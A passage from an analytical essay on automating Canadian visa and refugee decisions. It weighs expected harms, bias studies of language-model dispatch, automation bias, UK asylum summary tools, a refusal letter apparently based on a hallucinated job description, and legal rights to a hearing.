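In the ten invented files below, a person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and waiting for that person's decision causes 0.05 units of harm. A false grant always causes 1 unit of harm. A false refusal causes 1 unit under "equal harms" and 9 units under "unequal harms".

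| Chance of qualifying | Software, equal harms | Person, equal harms | Software, unequal harms | Person, unequal harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
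| 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

If the harms are equal, the four files from 30 to 80 per cent go to a person. The total expected harm from all ten decisions is then 0.91 units, compared with 1.61 if software makes them all and 1.50 if people do.

With unequal harms, the files at 40, 30, 10 and 2 per cent go to a person instead. Automation would add the most expected harm in the file at 10 per cent, which most people would call fairly certain to fail. Software grants the other six, including the applicant at 60 per cent, because a person would have a one-in-ten chance of refusing someone who qualified. This result assumes that people make both mistakes equally often. A member who gave claimants the benefit of the doubt would do better than the last column shows, and more files would go to people.

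Software refuses nobody in the unequal case, so the arithmetic alone can justify a ban on automatic refusals. If the two mistakes are about equally bad for visitor visas, software would refuse the files at 10 and 2 per cent. IRCC would then need another reason to ban automatic refusals, such as a belief that people deserve to have a person refuse them.

If the loss from waiting were 0.35 units instead of 0.05, the total loss from a human decision under equal harms would be 0.45, and no file would go to a person, not even the ones at 60 and 40 per cent. A government could therefore make automation look better by letting its backlog grow, without improving the software.

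### A confident model can still be wrong

The calculation works only if *p* is the applicant's actual chance of qualifying, but a model trained on past decisions predicts what officials would decide. If officials had refused nearly everyone who left home on a passport, the model might give the man in file C a 1 per cent chance, even though half of such claimants were refugees. With unequal harms, the expected loss would seem to be 0.09 units for an automatic refusal and 0.16 for a human decision, so the software would refuse him. The actual expected loss from refusing him is 4.5 units, fifty times the estimate.

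Developers can add a check that sends unusual files to a person. That would help after a coup, but claimants with passports were common in the old cases, so this man's file would not look unusual. A random review of automatic decisions, like the one IRCC carries out on about 10 per cent of its simplest visitor applications, would select his file about one time in ten. Even then, the reviewer might believe the same thing about passports.

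A fixed rule would protect him better because it would not depend on the model's confidence. The tribunal could require a hearing whenever a claim depends on testimony that nobody has tested. Staff can usually recognize such a claim by looking for independent evidence, which is easier than working out whether the testimony is true. Some easy claims would get hearings they didn't need.

### Formulas and experts

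Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which both had predicted outcomes such as patients' recovery and students' grades. The formulas usually did as well or better. In a review of 136 such studies published in 2000, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and that experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. A formula gives the same weight to the same fact every time, while an expert's judgment can change because of tiredness or the memory of one vivid case.

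These findings challenge the assumption that hard cases need human judgement. But researchers in those studies could find out whether the patient recovered or the student passed, and could build their formulas from those results. A developer working on refugee claims has only officials' decisions to use. The research shows that formulas can beat experts when the outcomes are known. That is a good reason to test them on questions such as whether visitors leave on time, but a much weaker reason to trust them with file C.

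The other reply is that a hearing produces new evidence, whereas a formula only weighs what is already in the file. Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula, for example when it predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight and we learn that they have just broken a leg. The member in file C might learn something equally important by asking how the man got through the airport.

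People who think members accept too many false claims can want a hearing for the same reason as people who think members refuse too many refugees. James Yousif, a former IRB member who wrote the C.D. Howe Institute's critique of paper decisions, argues that questioning can expose an invented story or show where a forged document came from.

Meeting people does not always improve predictions about them. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included interviews. An interviewer may learn a useful fact but then give too much weight to a nervous manner. The IRB could study this by asking members to write down a provisional decision before each hearing and then record what changed their minds. This wouldn't prove that the final decisions were right, but if members mostly changed their minds because of demeanour, the IRB would know it had a problem.

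This reply also supports hearings more directly than it supports human decision-makers. Software could in principle also ask the man about his passport. A tribunal that wants a person to ask has to show that the person would use the answer better, or that the claimant is entitled to a human decision whether or not it is more accurate.

### Bias in ambiguous police calls

A better reason to keep uncertain cases away from software would be that irrelevant details affect it more when the evidence is unclear. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven large language models for this. Each model read invented emergency calls and gave each one a priority level from 1 (no police officer needed) to 5 (immediate specialized response needed).

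The researchers wrote 15 pairs of calls. In the pairs on religion and race, one version mentioned a detail such as a hijab or a Black suspect, and the other left it out. In the pairs on gender, one version involved a woman and the other a man. Each model classified each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers.

Six pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight. In those, changing the detail moved a model's average priority by 0.015 of a level. In the other nine, which included a man loitering near a monument and a neighbour with bruises, the average shift was 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from those nine pairs.

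The shifts did not always follow the obvious stereotype. When the man involved appeared to be Muslim, the models on average gave a higher priority to a bag abandoned at a subway station but a lower one to the loitering call. In English, they rated a report of being followed home less urgent when the caller described the follower as Black. Gender made about twice as much difference in Mandarin as in English, so a test in one language could miss much of the problem in another.

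Guey and colleagues seem to have sorted the calls into clear and ambiguous after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the contrast. A five-level scale can also hide small effects, because a detail might make a model slightly less likely to treat a stabbing as urgent without moving the call down a level. The study measured whether the answer changed, not which answer was right.

The basic pattern could plausibly hold for refugee claims. The identity card and arrest reports in file D leave little room for an irrelevant detail to change the result. File C leaves a lot of room, and the man's name or ethnicity might affect how a model rates his credibility. But a refugee claim has far more evidence than a short phone call, and that evidence must meet a legal test. Religion is also often the reason for the claim, so a model that ignored it would be making a mistake too.

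The experiment also doesn't show that people would do better, because nobody gave human dispatchers the same calls. Ambiguous cases are hard for people too. Guey and colleagues cite research on 515,155 real police calls, in which dispatchers correctly classified 93 per cent of incidents in progress but only 83 per cent of the others. The experiment is a good reason not to let a language model decide file C on its own, but the IRB would have to give its members similar pairs of files to find out how much safer the man would be with a human decision-maker.

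### Software that can approve but not refuse

Approve-only automation can treat two equally deserving groups differently, even though anyone the software does not approve still gets a human decision. In an invented example, 1,000 people from each of countries X and Y apply for visitor visas, and 900 from each country qualify. The software approves applicants who have held a Canadian visa before, all of whom qualify. Twice as many applicants from X as from Y have held one, so twice as many get an approval in two weeks instead of waiting 12 for an officer's decision.

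| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 700 | 350 |
| An officer decides | 300 | 650 |
| Qualified applicants among those the officer decides | 200 | 550 |
| False refusals if officers wrongly refuse 10% of qualified applicants | 20 | 55 |
| False refusals if officers wrongly refuse 20% of qualified applicants | 40 | 110 |
| Average wait | 5 weeks | 8.5 weeks |

The software does not refuse anyone, but at the 10 per cent error rate, qualified applicants from country Y are almost three times as likely to be refused. They also wait longer on average and have to answer more questions. A refusal may stay on their records and make their next applications look less straightforward.

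Still, if officers had decided everything with the same 10 per cent error rate, they would have wrongly refused 90 people from each country. The software helps both groups, but one more than the other. It should be kept if the number of mistakes matters most, though people who care mainly about equal treatment have reason to object.

That defence fails if officers become more suspicious of the files left to them. At a 20 per cent error rate, they wrongly refuse 110 people from country Y, more than they would have without the software. Applicants from country X are still better off. IRCC trains officers not to count the absence of an automatic approval against anyone, and in this example, whether applicants from country Y gain or lose depends on that training.

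The department could also reduce the gap by keeping the same number of officers. The software approves 1,050 of the 2,000 applicants, so officers would have roughly twice as long for each remaining file. If the department cut staff instead, applicants from country Y would lose most of that benefit. Publishing refusal rates and waiting times by country, with automatic and human decisions combined, would show whether those applicants had benefited.

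### Refugee claims accepted without a hearing

The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada (IRB) also uses paper reviews only to approve refugee claims, and people sort the claims. Under its *Instructions governing the streaming of less complex claims*, which the chairperson signed in January 2019, this "file review" is for claims that look clearly well founded from the documents.

Staff first consider the claimant's country and type of claim. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board's March 2026 briefing for a parliamentary committee, members must have accepted at least 80 per cent of similar claims at regular hearings. These claimants must generally have reliable identity documents, the evidence of danger must be clear, and complicated legal issues must be uncommon. The claimant also needs personal evidence, such as a membership card or a medical report.

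The Board then gives the minister at least 22 days to intervene. If the minister does not, and the border agency has finished its security screening, a member reads the file and either accepts the claim or sends it to a hearing. Claims that raise credibility problems or doubts about identity also go to a hearing. Members accepted 45,500 claims without a hearing from 2019 to 2025, about 12 per cent of all the claims the Board finalized.

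Most claims that staff select still go to a hearing. Gunn Reid's *39,000 refugee claims approved without oral hearings since 2020, federal records show*, an article for the conservative outlet Rebel News, reports the government's answer to a Conservative MP's question. From 2020 to 2025, the Board screened 128,116 claims for possible file review. Members accepted 39,310 on paper, close to the Board's own total, and 80,562 went to short or regular hearings. Members rejected 12,131 claims, or about 15 per cent of those sent to a hearing. These would have been granted if members had accepted every claim staff selected.

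Yousif wants the Board to end the process. He argues that documents can be forged and that a security check is only as reliable as the identity papers and databases it uses. He quotes an internal warning that the countries with high acceptance rates, often because of conflict, also raise the greatest security concerns. The Board published its list of eligible countries and claim types from January 2019 to November 2020, and Yousif thinks this showed smugglers which invented stories were most likely to work.

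The Board replies that border or immigration officers interview every adult claimant before the claim reaches it. The chairperson, Manon Brassard, also told the committee that ending file review would mean fewer decisions each year and higher costs for interpreters and legal aid, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #23 for Citizenship and Immigration in the 45th Parliament*. The main purpose of an early interview is to establish who the claimant is and whether the claim is eligible, so it may catch a false identity, but it does not fully test the claimant's story.

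Nobody knows how many false grants the process produces. Gunn Reid reports that the government later tried to end refugee status in only 15 of the 39,310 paper cases. That count may miss false grants, because officials seldom look for a lie unless something makes them suspicious. It may also include cases where the original grant was correct, since a refugee can lose status because of later events.

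Yousif's claim that the list is circular is less convincing. He argues that accepting claims on paper keeps a country's acceptance rate high, which then keeps the country on the list. But the Board says it counts only the results of regular hearings. If so, accepting claims on paper could instead lower the country's rate, because the strongest claims would be accepted without a hearing, leaving the weaker ones to be counted.

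He has a better point about the influence of staff. Selecting a file signals to the member that the claim could probably succeed without a hearing. Accepting it is also less work, because a refusal needs careful written reasons that can withstand an appeal. The Board answers that members don't follow staff automatically, since they sent 60 per cent of the 2025 files to hearings. But that figure doesn't show how many accepted claims would have gone to a hearing if nobody had marked them as simple. Software that marked claims this way would create the same problem on a larger scale.

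By May 2026 the Board had paused paper acceptances for a different reason. Bill C-12 requires claimants to be physically in Canada when the Board decides their claims. Eligible claims go to an expedited hearing until the Board has adjusted its procedures.

### Where the four files would go

The woman in file A could safely go through approve-only software, because a mistake either way is fairly minor and an officer would still assess her if the software did not approve her.

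Deferring uncertain cases to people offers little guidance on the family in file B. A model might predict with 95 per cent confidence that officers would refuse them, but that would only be a prediction about how generous officers are. The case for having a person decide does not depend on uncertainty. Parliament gave the minister and the minister's officers the power to make exceptions, and predicting how they will use that power, even confidently, does not exercise it.

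The man in file C should get a hearing because his claim depends on his own account, even if a model predicts that he would almost certainly lose.

File D is the best candidate for a quick grant. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's undated information sheet *Less complex claims* gives examples of claims suitable for file review, including those from Ahmadis, Christians and Shias from Pakistan and from anyone from Syria. Once staff had checked the woman's identity card, a member could accept her claim on paper or, while the pause lasts, after an expedited hearing.

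Letting software make that final grant would save her very little time, because a member needs only hours to read a file. In the first nine months of the 2025–26 fiscal year, less complex claims still took 16 months, compared with 20 for the rest. At the end of 2025, about 100,400 claims were still waiting for the border agency to finish security screening, so faster screening would help her more than removing the member from the decision.

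## Whether a human reviewer stays in control

Software can still influence a decision when an uncertain file is sent to a person, who may start from a machine's summary or already know that a program marked the file as complex. Most governments accept this compromise, in which AI assists and a person decides. It protects the man in file C only if the member would notice that the software was wrong and decide differently.

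### How assistance can steer a decision

Triage affects what an officer expects before reading the file. Suppose 90 per cent of all visitor applicants qualify but only 80 per cent of the recently widowed do, and the software marks the woman in file A as complex because her husband has died. An officer who sees the mark might reasonably lower her chance from 90 to 80 per cent, which cuts the odds from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1. If the officer then reads that she is a widow and cuts the odds by the same proportion again, her chance falls to 64 per cent because her husband's death has been counted against her twice. The officer could avoid this only by knowing why the software marked the file, and IRCC does not show officers the rules.

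In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Jagannathan reports that immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed believes officers look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk. But across thousands of refusals, she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times. Either the flags seldom reach officers or officers seldom write them down. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part.

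A summary determines which facts the reader sees first. Suppose the man in file C testifies that his brother bribed an officer at the airport. A one-page summary might mention that the man left on his own passport but omit the bribe, so the member would start out seeing a gap in his story that his testimony had already filled. The member could catch an invented fact by looking for it in the transcript, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing in the summary prompts the member to look for what is missing. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) discusses how Canadian courts have begun to consider whether decisions made with tools like Chinook are sound.

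Recommendations can work as anchors, pulling people's own answers towards the first answer they see. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. A software recommendation contains more information than a wheel, so it is sensible for an officer to give it some weight, but the officer may give it just as much weight when the file contradicts it.

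IRCC's tools may recommend approval but not refusal, so officers who rely too heavily on their recommendations should mainly err by approving applications they should have refused. Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, doubts that the line between informing and recommending is so clear. She told Canadian Lawyer that presenting information in a way that leads to a certain outcome is "basically making a recommendation".

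Time pressure makes each of these effects stronger. Moayyed cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. At 250 words a minute, that is time to read about one page, so an officer with a summary and an 80-page file would read the summary. In Daily Hive's *Canada is using AI to speed up immigration applications*, Mario Bellissimo, another immigration lawyer, describes a refusal whose reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. He doubts that anyone reviewed it properly. But an officer could have read the file first and saved everything at once, so the timestamp alone proves little.

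### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this bias leads people to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. Researchers have observed both mistakes in settings such as aviation. An officer could make the second mistake by assuming that a bank statement is genuine because the fraud software did not flag it. The size of the bias varies with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

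Some recent measurements of how often people follow an algorithm's incorrect advice are fairly low. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public did so in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' lower rate suggests that training or experience can help people resist bad advice, though the cadets were not much more willing than the public to accept good advice.

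Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction did not defer to it more than those who believed a human expert had. An experiment with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result. However, the experiments only compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a person. Officials who follow bad advice equally often from a program and from a colleague would show no automation bias, but they would still make bad decisions about applicants.

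In one experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whoever made the prediction. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. Immigration officers might use software just as selectively, accepting its warnings about applicants from countries they distrust but double-checking its approvals of them.

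Front-line officials interviewed for Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* mostly described combining an algorithm's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews are weak evidence on this point, because people may not notice how much a tool has influenced them.

The best evidence for the compromise comes from US child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 4,681 cases, in which some child protection workers saw an algorithm's predictions while deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm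 alone.

Those workers had information the algorithm lacked, and the researchers could check hospital records to see whether children were safer. A trial of refugee decisions could use the same random assignment, but nobody has equivalent records for people Canada has removed.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green (2021), who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. He argues as follows:

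1. The policies rely on people to catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools.
4. When a tool does harm, its vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing it.

Premise 2 is too strong as a general rule. The child protection workers used an algorithm well, and many people in the experiments rejected advice they should have taken. But a government cannot assume that its own officers will do as well as the child protection workers, since they may have less time, worse information or no way to learn about their mistakes.

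Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it must justify using an algorithm for that decision and show through testing that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. The proposal makes sense even if people are often good overseers, because an agency whose officers catch mistakes should be able to demonstrate it. IRCC would have to publish a test of its officers along with each impact assessment.

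### The UK's asylum summaries

The UK has tried the compromise on real asylum claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two generative AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation summarizes asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarizes the department's published information about conditions in other countries.

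| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June; September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The average time spent reviewing a transcript fell by 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, from roughly 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision. These figures come from logs the participants filled in themselves, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than ones that represented the whole system.

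Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked every one and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible precaution with real claimants, but it meant the trial could not test the main safeguard, which is caseworkers' ability to catch bad summaries. If 1,000 claims produced 90 bad summaries and caseworkers noticed two-thirds of them, 30 people would still have a decision influenced by a bad summary. Nobody knows whether caseworkers would actually notice more or fewer than two-thirds.

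The Home Office found that the summaries had no measurable effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar share, and they did not attribute any of the faults they found to the summaries. The evaluation does not give the sample size, and it acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test fully for different effects on different groups. Evaluators also interviewed caseworkers to find out whether they had come to rely on the summaries. None of them thought a summary had influenced their decisions, but a caseworker who had been anchored by a summary would probably say the same.

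Caseworkers were less sure about the summaries themselves. In a survey after the first phase, 77 per cent of the 26 who replied said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. Page references would make an invented fact easier to catch, but not an omission.

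Both tools have since gone into wider use. The search tool is available to every asylum decision-maker, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, a critique by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group. An MP asked about error rates on 10 April 2026, and ten days later the minister, Norris, repeated the 9 per cent figure from the 2024 pilot (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The summary tool became operational a week after that reply. In an answer dated the next day, Norris said the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback.

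According to the same answer, caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and quality checks cover whether they considered every document. That rule is hard to reconcile with the time saved, which came from reviewing transcripts faster. The pilot cannot show whether the summaries made long transcripts easier to follow, which would be a real gain, or whether caseworkers skimmed the parts the summaries covered, which would defeat the rule.

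Claimants would struggle to find this out, because the Home Office does not tell people when it uses the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a notice for a university event. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for published findings, independent review and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers. The organization also worked with lawyers on a legal opinion, reported by EIN, an immigration law information service. The lawyers argue that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than indexing the evidence, and that applicants might be able to challenge decisions on that ground.

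### Germany's dialect software

A score can mislead a careful official even when its error rate is public. Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software to help check where asylum seekers without identity papers come from. The applicant describes a picture aloud, and the software estimates the probability that the speech belongs to each of several dialects. An official then considers the result with the other evidence. In the early years, German authorities reported error rates of roughly 15 to 20 per cent, though later versions may be more accurate.

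Suppose 1,000 applicants say they are Syrian and 960 of them are telling the truth. If the software is wrong about 15 per cent of both groups, it contradicts 144 truthful applicants and 34 untruthful ones. About four in five of the people it contradicts are therefore telling the truth. An official who knew only the error rate might think that a contradiction was 85 per cent likely to be right, and would question a truthful applicant as if he had very probably lied. To use the result properly, the official needs an estimate of what share of applicants lie about their origins, which the software cannot supply.

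### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was doing research and teaching at McMaster University in Ontario. The refusal letter said her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming, and described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done that work or claimed to. The *Toronto Star* broke the story in March, and a Canadian lawyer's newspaper column, *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), recounts it.

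The letter stated that IRCC had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. It is thought to be the first refusal in which the department acknowledged using generative AI. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, believed the software had "hallucinated my client's job description", according to the Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), which relays the *Star*'s report. IRCC replied that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no role in it. The department reopened the file after Vukelic asked it to reconsider.

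Vukelic's explanation is plausible but unproven. An officer could have pasted in duties from another applicant's file, or the software could have received the wrong document and summarized it accurately. IRCC could settle this by releasing the software's input and output and the officer's notes. Whichever explanation is right, the human check failed, because someone who compared the letter with Adé's application should have seen that they described different jobs.

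IRCC also told Jagannathan that officers may not use generative AI tools when deciding an application. According to Global News, the immigration minister's press secretary, Taous Ait, listed "generating summaries for officers" among AI's tasks but said AI plays no role in decisions. Like IRCC's AI strategy, she treats summaries as separate from the decision. But the department refused Adé because of a description of her duties. If software wrote that description, it supplied the reason for the refusal, even though an officer chose the outcome.

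One case cannot show how often this happens. The error in Adé's case was also unusually easy to spot, because immunology and robot wiring are so different. If the letter had said that she mainly supervised students when she mainly ran experiments, an officer could have missed the mistake, and she might have thought that IRCC had weighed her evidence differently.

### The rise in court challenges

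Lawyers who think automation has made decisions worse point to the rise in immigration cases at the Federal Court. The court received about 6,400 in 2020, roughly as many as in earlier years. It received 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to Global News. In the first three months of 2026 it received 6,600, a slightly slower pace than the year before. Most of these cases do not concern refugees.

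Jacqueline Bonisteel, an Ottawa immigration lawyer, attributes part of the rise to officers spending less time on each file. She says that five years ago a refusal usually gave some sign that an officer had engaged with the evidence, but now she sees the same "canned lines" in almost every one. IRCC refused a visitor visa to a client of Nalini Reddy, a Winnipeg lawyer, because of the client's family ties in Canada. The client's partner is Canadian, but her children and the rest of her family are in the Philippines.

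IRCC denies that technology is to blame. Ait points to larger numbers of applications and decisions, and to more applicants than the government's immigration targets allow. Paul Crampton, the court's former chief justice, similarly said in 2025 that more people wanted to come, which led to more refusals and more challenges. Bonisteel accepts that demand and tighter limits could account for some of the increase.

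The number of court filings depends on how many people IRCC refuses and what share of them sue. If refusals rose from 100,000 to 400,000 and the share who sued rose from 6 to 7 per cent, filings would rise from 6,000 to 28,000, mostly because there were more refusals. If refusals had only doubled, to 200,000, 28,000 filings would mean that the share had risen to 14 per cent. Even that increase would not prove that decisions had become worse. Applicants might sue more often because they had fewer other ways to stay, or because a standard paragraph left them unsure whether anyone had read their evidence.

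The timing of the rise in filings does not fit any one tool well either. Every IRCC office had Chinook by July 2019, but filings were still normal in 2020, a year the pandemic makes hard to interpret. They rose by half in 2021, before the department extended its visitor visa triage worldwide.

IRCC introduced that system for China and India in 2018 and for other countries in 2022, so the department could compare the number of challenges per 1,000 refusals before and after each date. It could also count how often the court set a refusal aside or IRCC agreed to reconsider. If successful challenges rose in each group of countries soon after the system was introduced there, and not elsewhere, the lawyers' explanation would be much more convincing.

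### What real control would take

An officer needs enough time to disagree with a tool. The UK tool cut the average time to review a transcript from about 72 minutes to 49. If managers then set a quota based on 49 minutes, a caseworker who distrusted a summary would fall behind by checking it properly. A department could instead base the quota on the time a full reading takes and let officers spend any time the tool saves on harder files. Processing would speed up less, but officers would have time to check the summaries.

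The officer also needs the whole file, with each statement in the summary linked to its source. When the software makes a recommendation, a member who wrote down a provisional view before seeing it would be less exposed to anchoring, and the tribunal could later see how often the recommendation changed a member's mind. This takes longer than starting from the recommendation, so it makes more sense in file C than in file A.

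Officers must be able to overrule the software in practice as well as on paper. If agreeing with it takes one click and overruling it takes a page of reasons and a supervisor's approval, tired officers will agree. Asking for a short reason tied to the original evidence, whether they agree or disagree, would remove that incentive.

A department should then measure how often officers disagree with the software and how often they are right to do so. In the invented example below, software makes recommendations on 1,000 files and gets 100 wrong.

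| Reviewer | Recommendations overturned | Overturned correctly | Overturned wrongly | Errors in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reads carefully | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Overturns at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

The last two reviewers disagree with the tool equally often, so the rate of disagreement alone can't distinguish them. Even the careful reviewer removes only a fifth of the errors, because some of the reversals are mistakes.

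For refugee claims, nobody can fill in most of this table, since the correct answer is usually unknown. But someone can check whether a summary matches its transcript. The IRB or IRCC could take old files, plant mistakes such as a missing bribe or a wrong date in some of the summaries, and count how many officers found them under normal time limits. This would test the part of the process that the UK pilot left out, without putting anyone's claim at risk.

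Supporters of AI assistance can reply that officials working without AI under the same pressure also miss evidence, and can copy flawed reasons from one decision to the next. Andrew Koltun, an Ontario immigration lawyer, had an Afghan client who won in court because an officer had not looked at all the evidence. The next decision copied the first one's reasons and repeated the mistake.

In *Horvath v. Canada*, the RPD cancelled a man's refugee status after learning that Hungary had convicted him of harassing his former partner. The main question was whether harassment was serious enough to exclude him from protection. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that the RPD answered it with a quotation from a Federal Court judgment that does not exist. Justice Angus Grant of the Federal Court sent the case back for a new decision in November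 2026.

Nobody suggested in court that the member had used AI, which the IRB forbids in writing decisions, although an invented quotation looks like a typical language model mistake. The man's own lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, does not believe AI was involved. He thinks the member was careless and misunderstood the large volume of case law the government had submitted. If he is right, a decision written without AI still contained an invented quotation, and a program that checked quotations against published judgments might have caught it.

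The reply means that any test of assisted officers needs a comparison group with the same files and time but no software. If officers with summaries found more of the important evidence than those without, even with the planted mistakes, keeping summaries out of file C would probably make the man less safe. If they found less, the summaries would be putting him at risk to save time, and he would be better off waiting for someone to read his claim.

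## The right to be heard, to get reasons and to have a court review them

If a trial showed that software judged claims like file C more accurately than members do, some people would still want a member to decide. They would argue that the claimant must be heard, that he must get reasons that address his case, or that someone accountable for the decision must make it. Canadian law supports all three arguments to some extent. But judges developed that law when every decision-maker was human, so they seldom had to ask whether a good procedure without a human decision-maker would be enough.

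Requiring a human decision-maker could leave more refugees without protection. If 500 of 1,000 claimants were refugees, and software would wrongly refuse 25 of them while members would wrongly refuse 75, keeping the members would deny protection to 50 more refugees. Nobody has shown that software is this accurate, but anyone who thinks people should decide however accurate the software is has to be willing to defend that result.

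### Being heard

The main Canadian authority on refugee hearings is *Singh v. Minister of Employment and Immigration*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. At the time, an officer examined claimants under oath and sent the transcript to the minister, who decided the claim on a committee's advice. Claimants could ask an appeal board to reconsider, but the board held a hearing only if it already thought the claim would probably succeed. Claimants had little chance to answer the information used against them.

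All six judges ruled for the claimants, three under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and three under the older Canadian Bill of Rights. Justice Bertha Wilson, writing for the three who relied on the Charter, held that fundamental justice requires an oral hearing where there is a serious issue of credibility. She rejected the government's argument about the burden of holding more hearings.

*Singh* therefore protects the man in file C, whose claim depends on whether a member believes him, but it does not prevent a member from accepting the claim of the woman in file D without a hearing.

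If a hearing is meant to let claimants learn of doubts about their claims and answer them, a program might provide one. It could ask the man how he got through the airport, tell him which answer seemed inconsistent and let him correct the transcript, which would address Wilson's concern better than the officials did in 1985.

A hearing may also matter because another person listens. Someone who was beaten may reasonably want to describe it to somebody who knows what pain and fear are like, and only a human can offer that. This reason has less support in *Singh*, which was mainly about a fair chance to state and answer a case. Some claimants might find it easier to describe a sexual assault to a machine than to a stranger, so a tribunal that values hearings because a person listens should ask claimants what they prefer.

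The right to be heard is weakest in a pre-removal risk assessment (PRRA), where a hearing depends mainly on whether the applicant's credibility will decide the result. An officer who rejects an application for insufficient evidence may not have to hold a hearing, even if the real reason is that the officer doesn't believe the applicant. Lawyers call this a veiled credibility finding.

Mondaq's *4 Real Cases Where One Mistake Ruined A Canada Visa Application* describes a 2026 case, *Benson*, in which an officer refused a Nigerian man's pre-removal risk assessment (PRRA) application without a hearing. The officer called his evidence vague but never determined whether he was gay or whether that would put him at risk. If the word "vague" had appeared in a machine-generated summary of his statement, an officer could easily have adopted it and concluded that there was no reason to hold a hearing.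 Rehaag recommends repealing the one-year bar or, failing that, adding exemptions, stronger procedural protections and more openness about PRRA decisions.

### Reasons that answer the case

Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman who had overstayed a visit and had four children in Canada, applied for humanitarian and compassionate (H&C) relief in the 1990s, and an officer refused her. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the degree of fairness that officials owe a person depends on several factors, including how much the decision matters to that person. Baker was entitled to reasons but not to an oral hearing, because she could put her case in writing.

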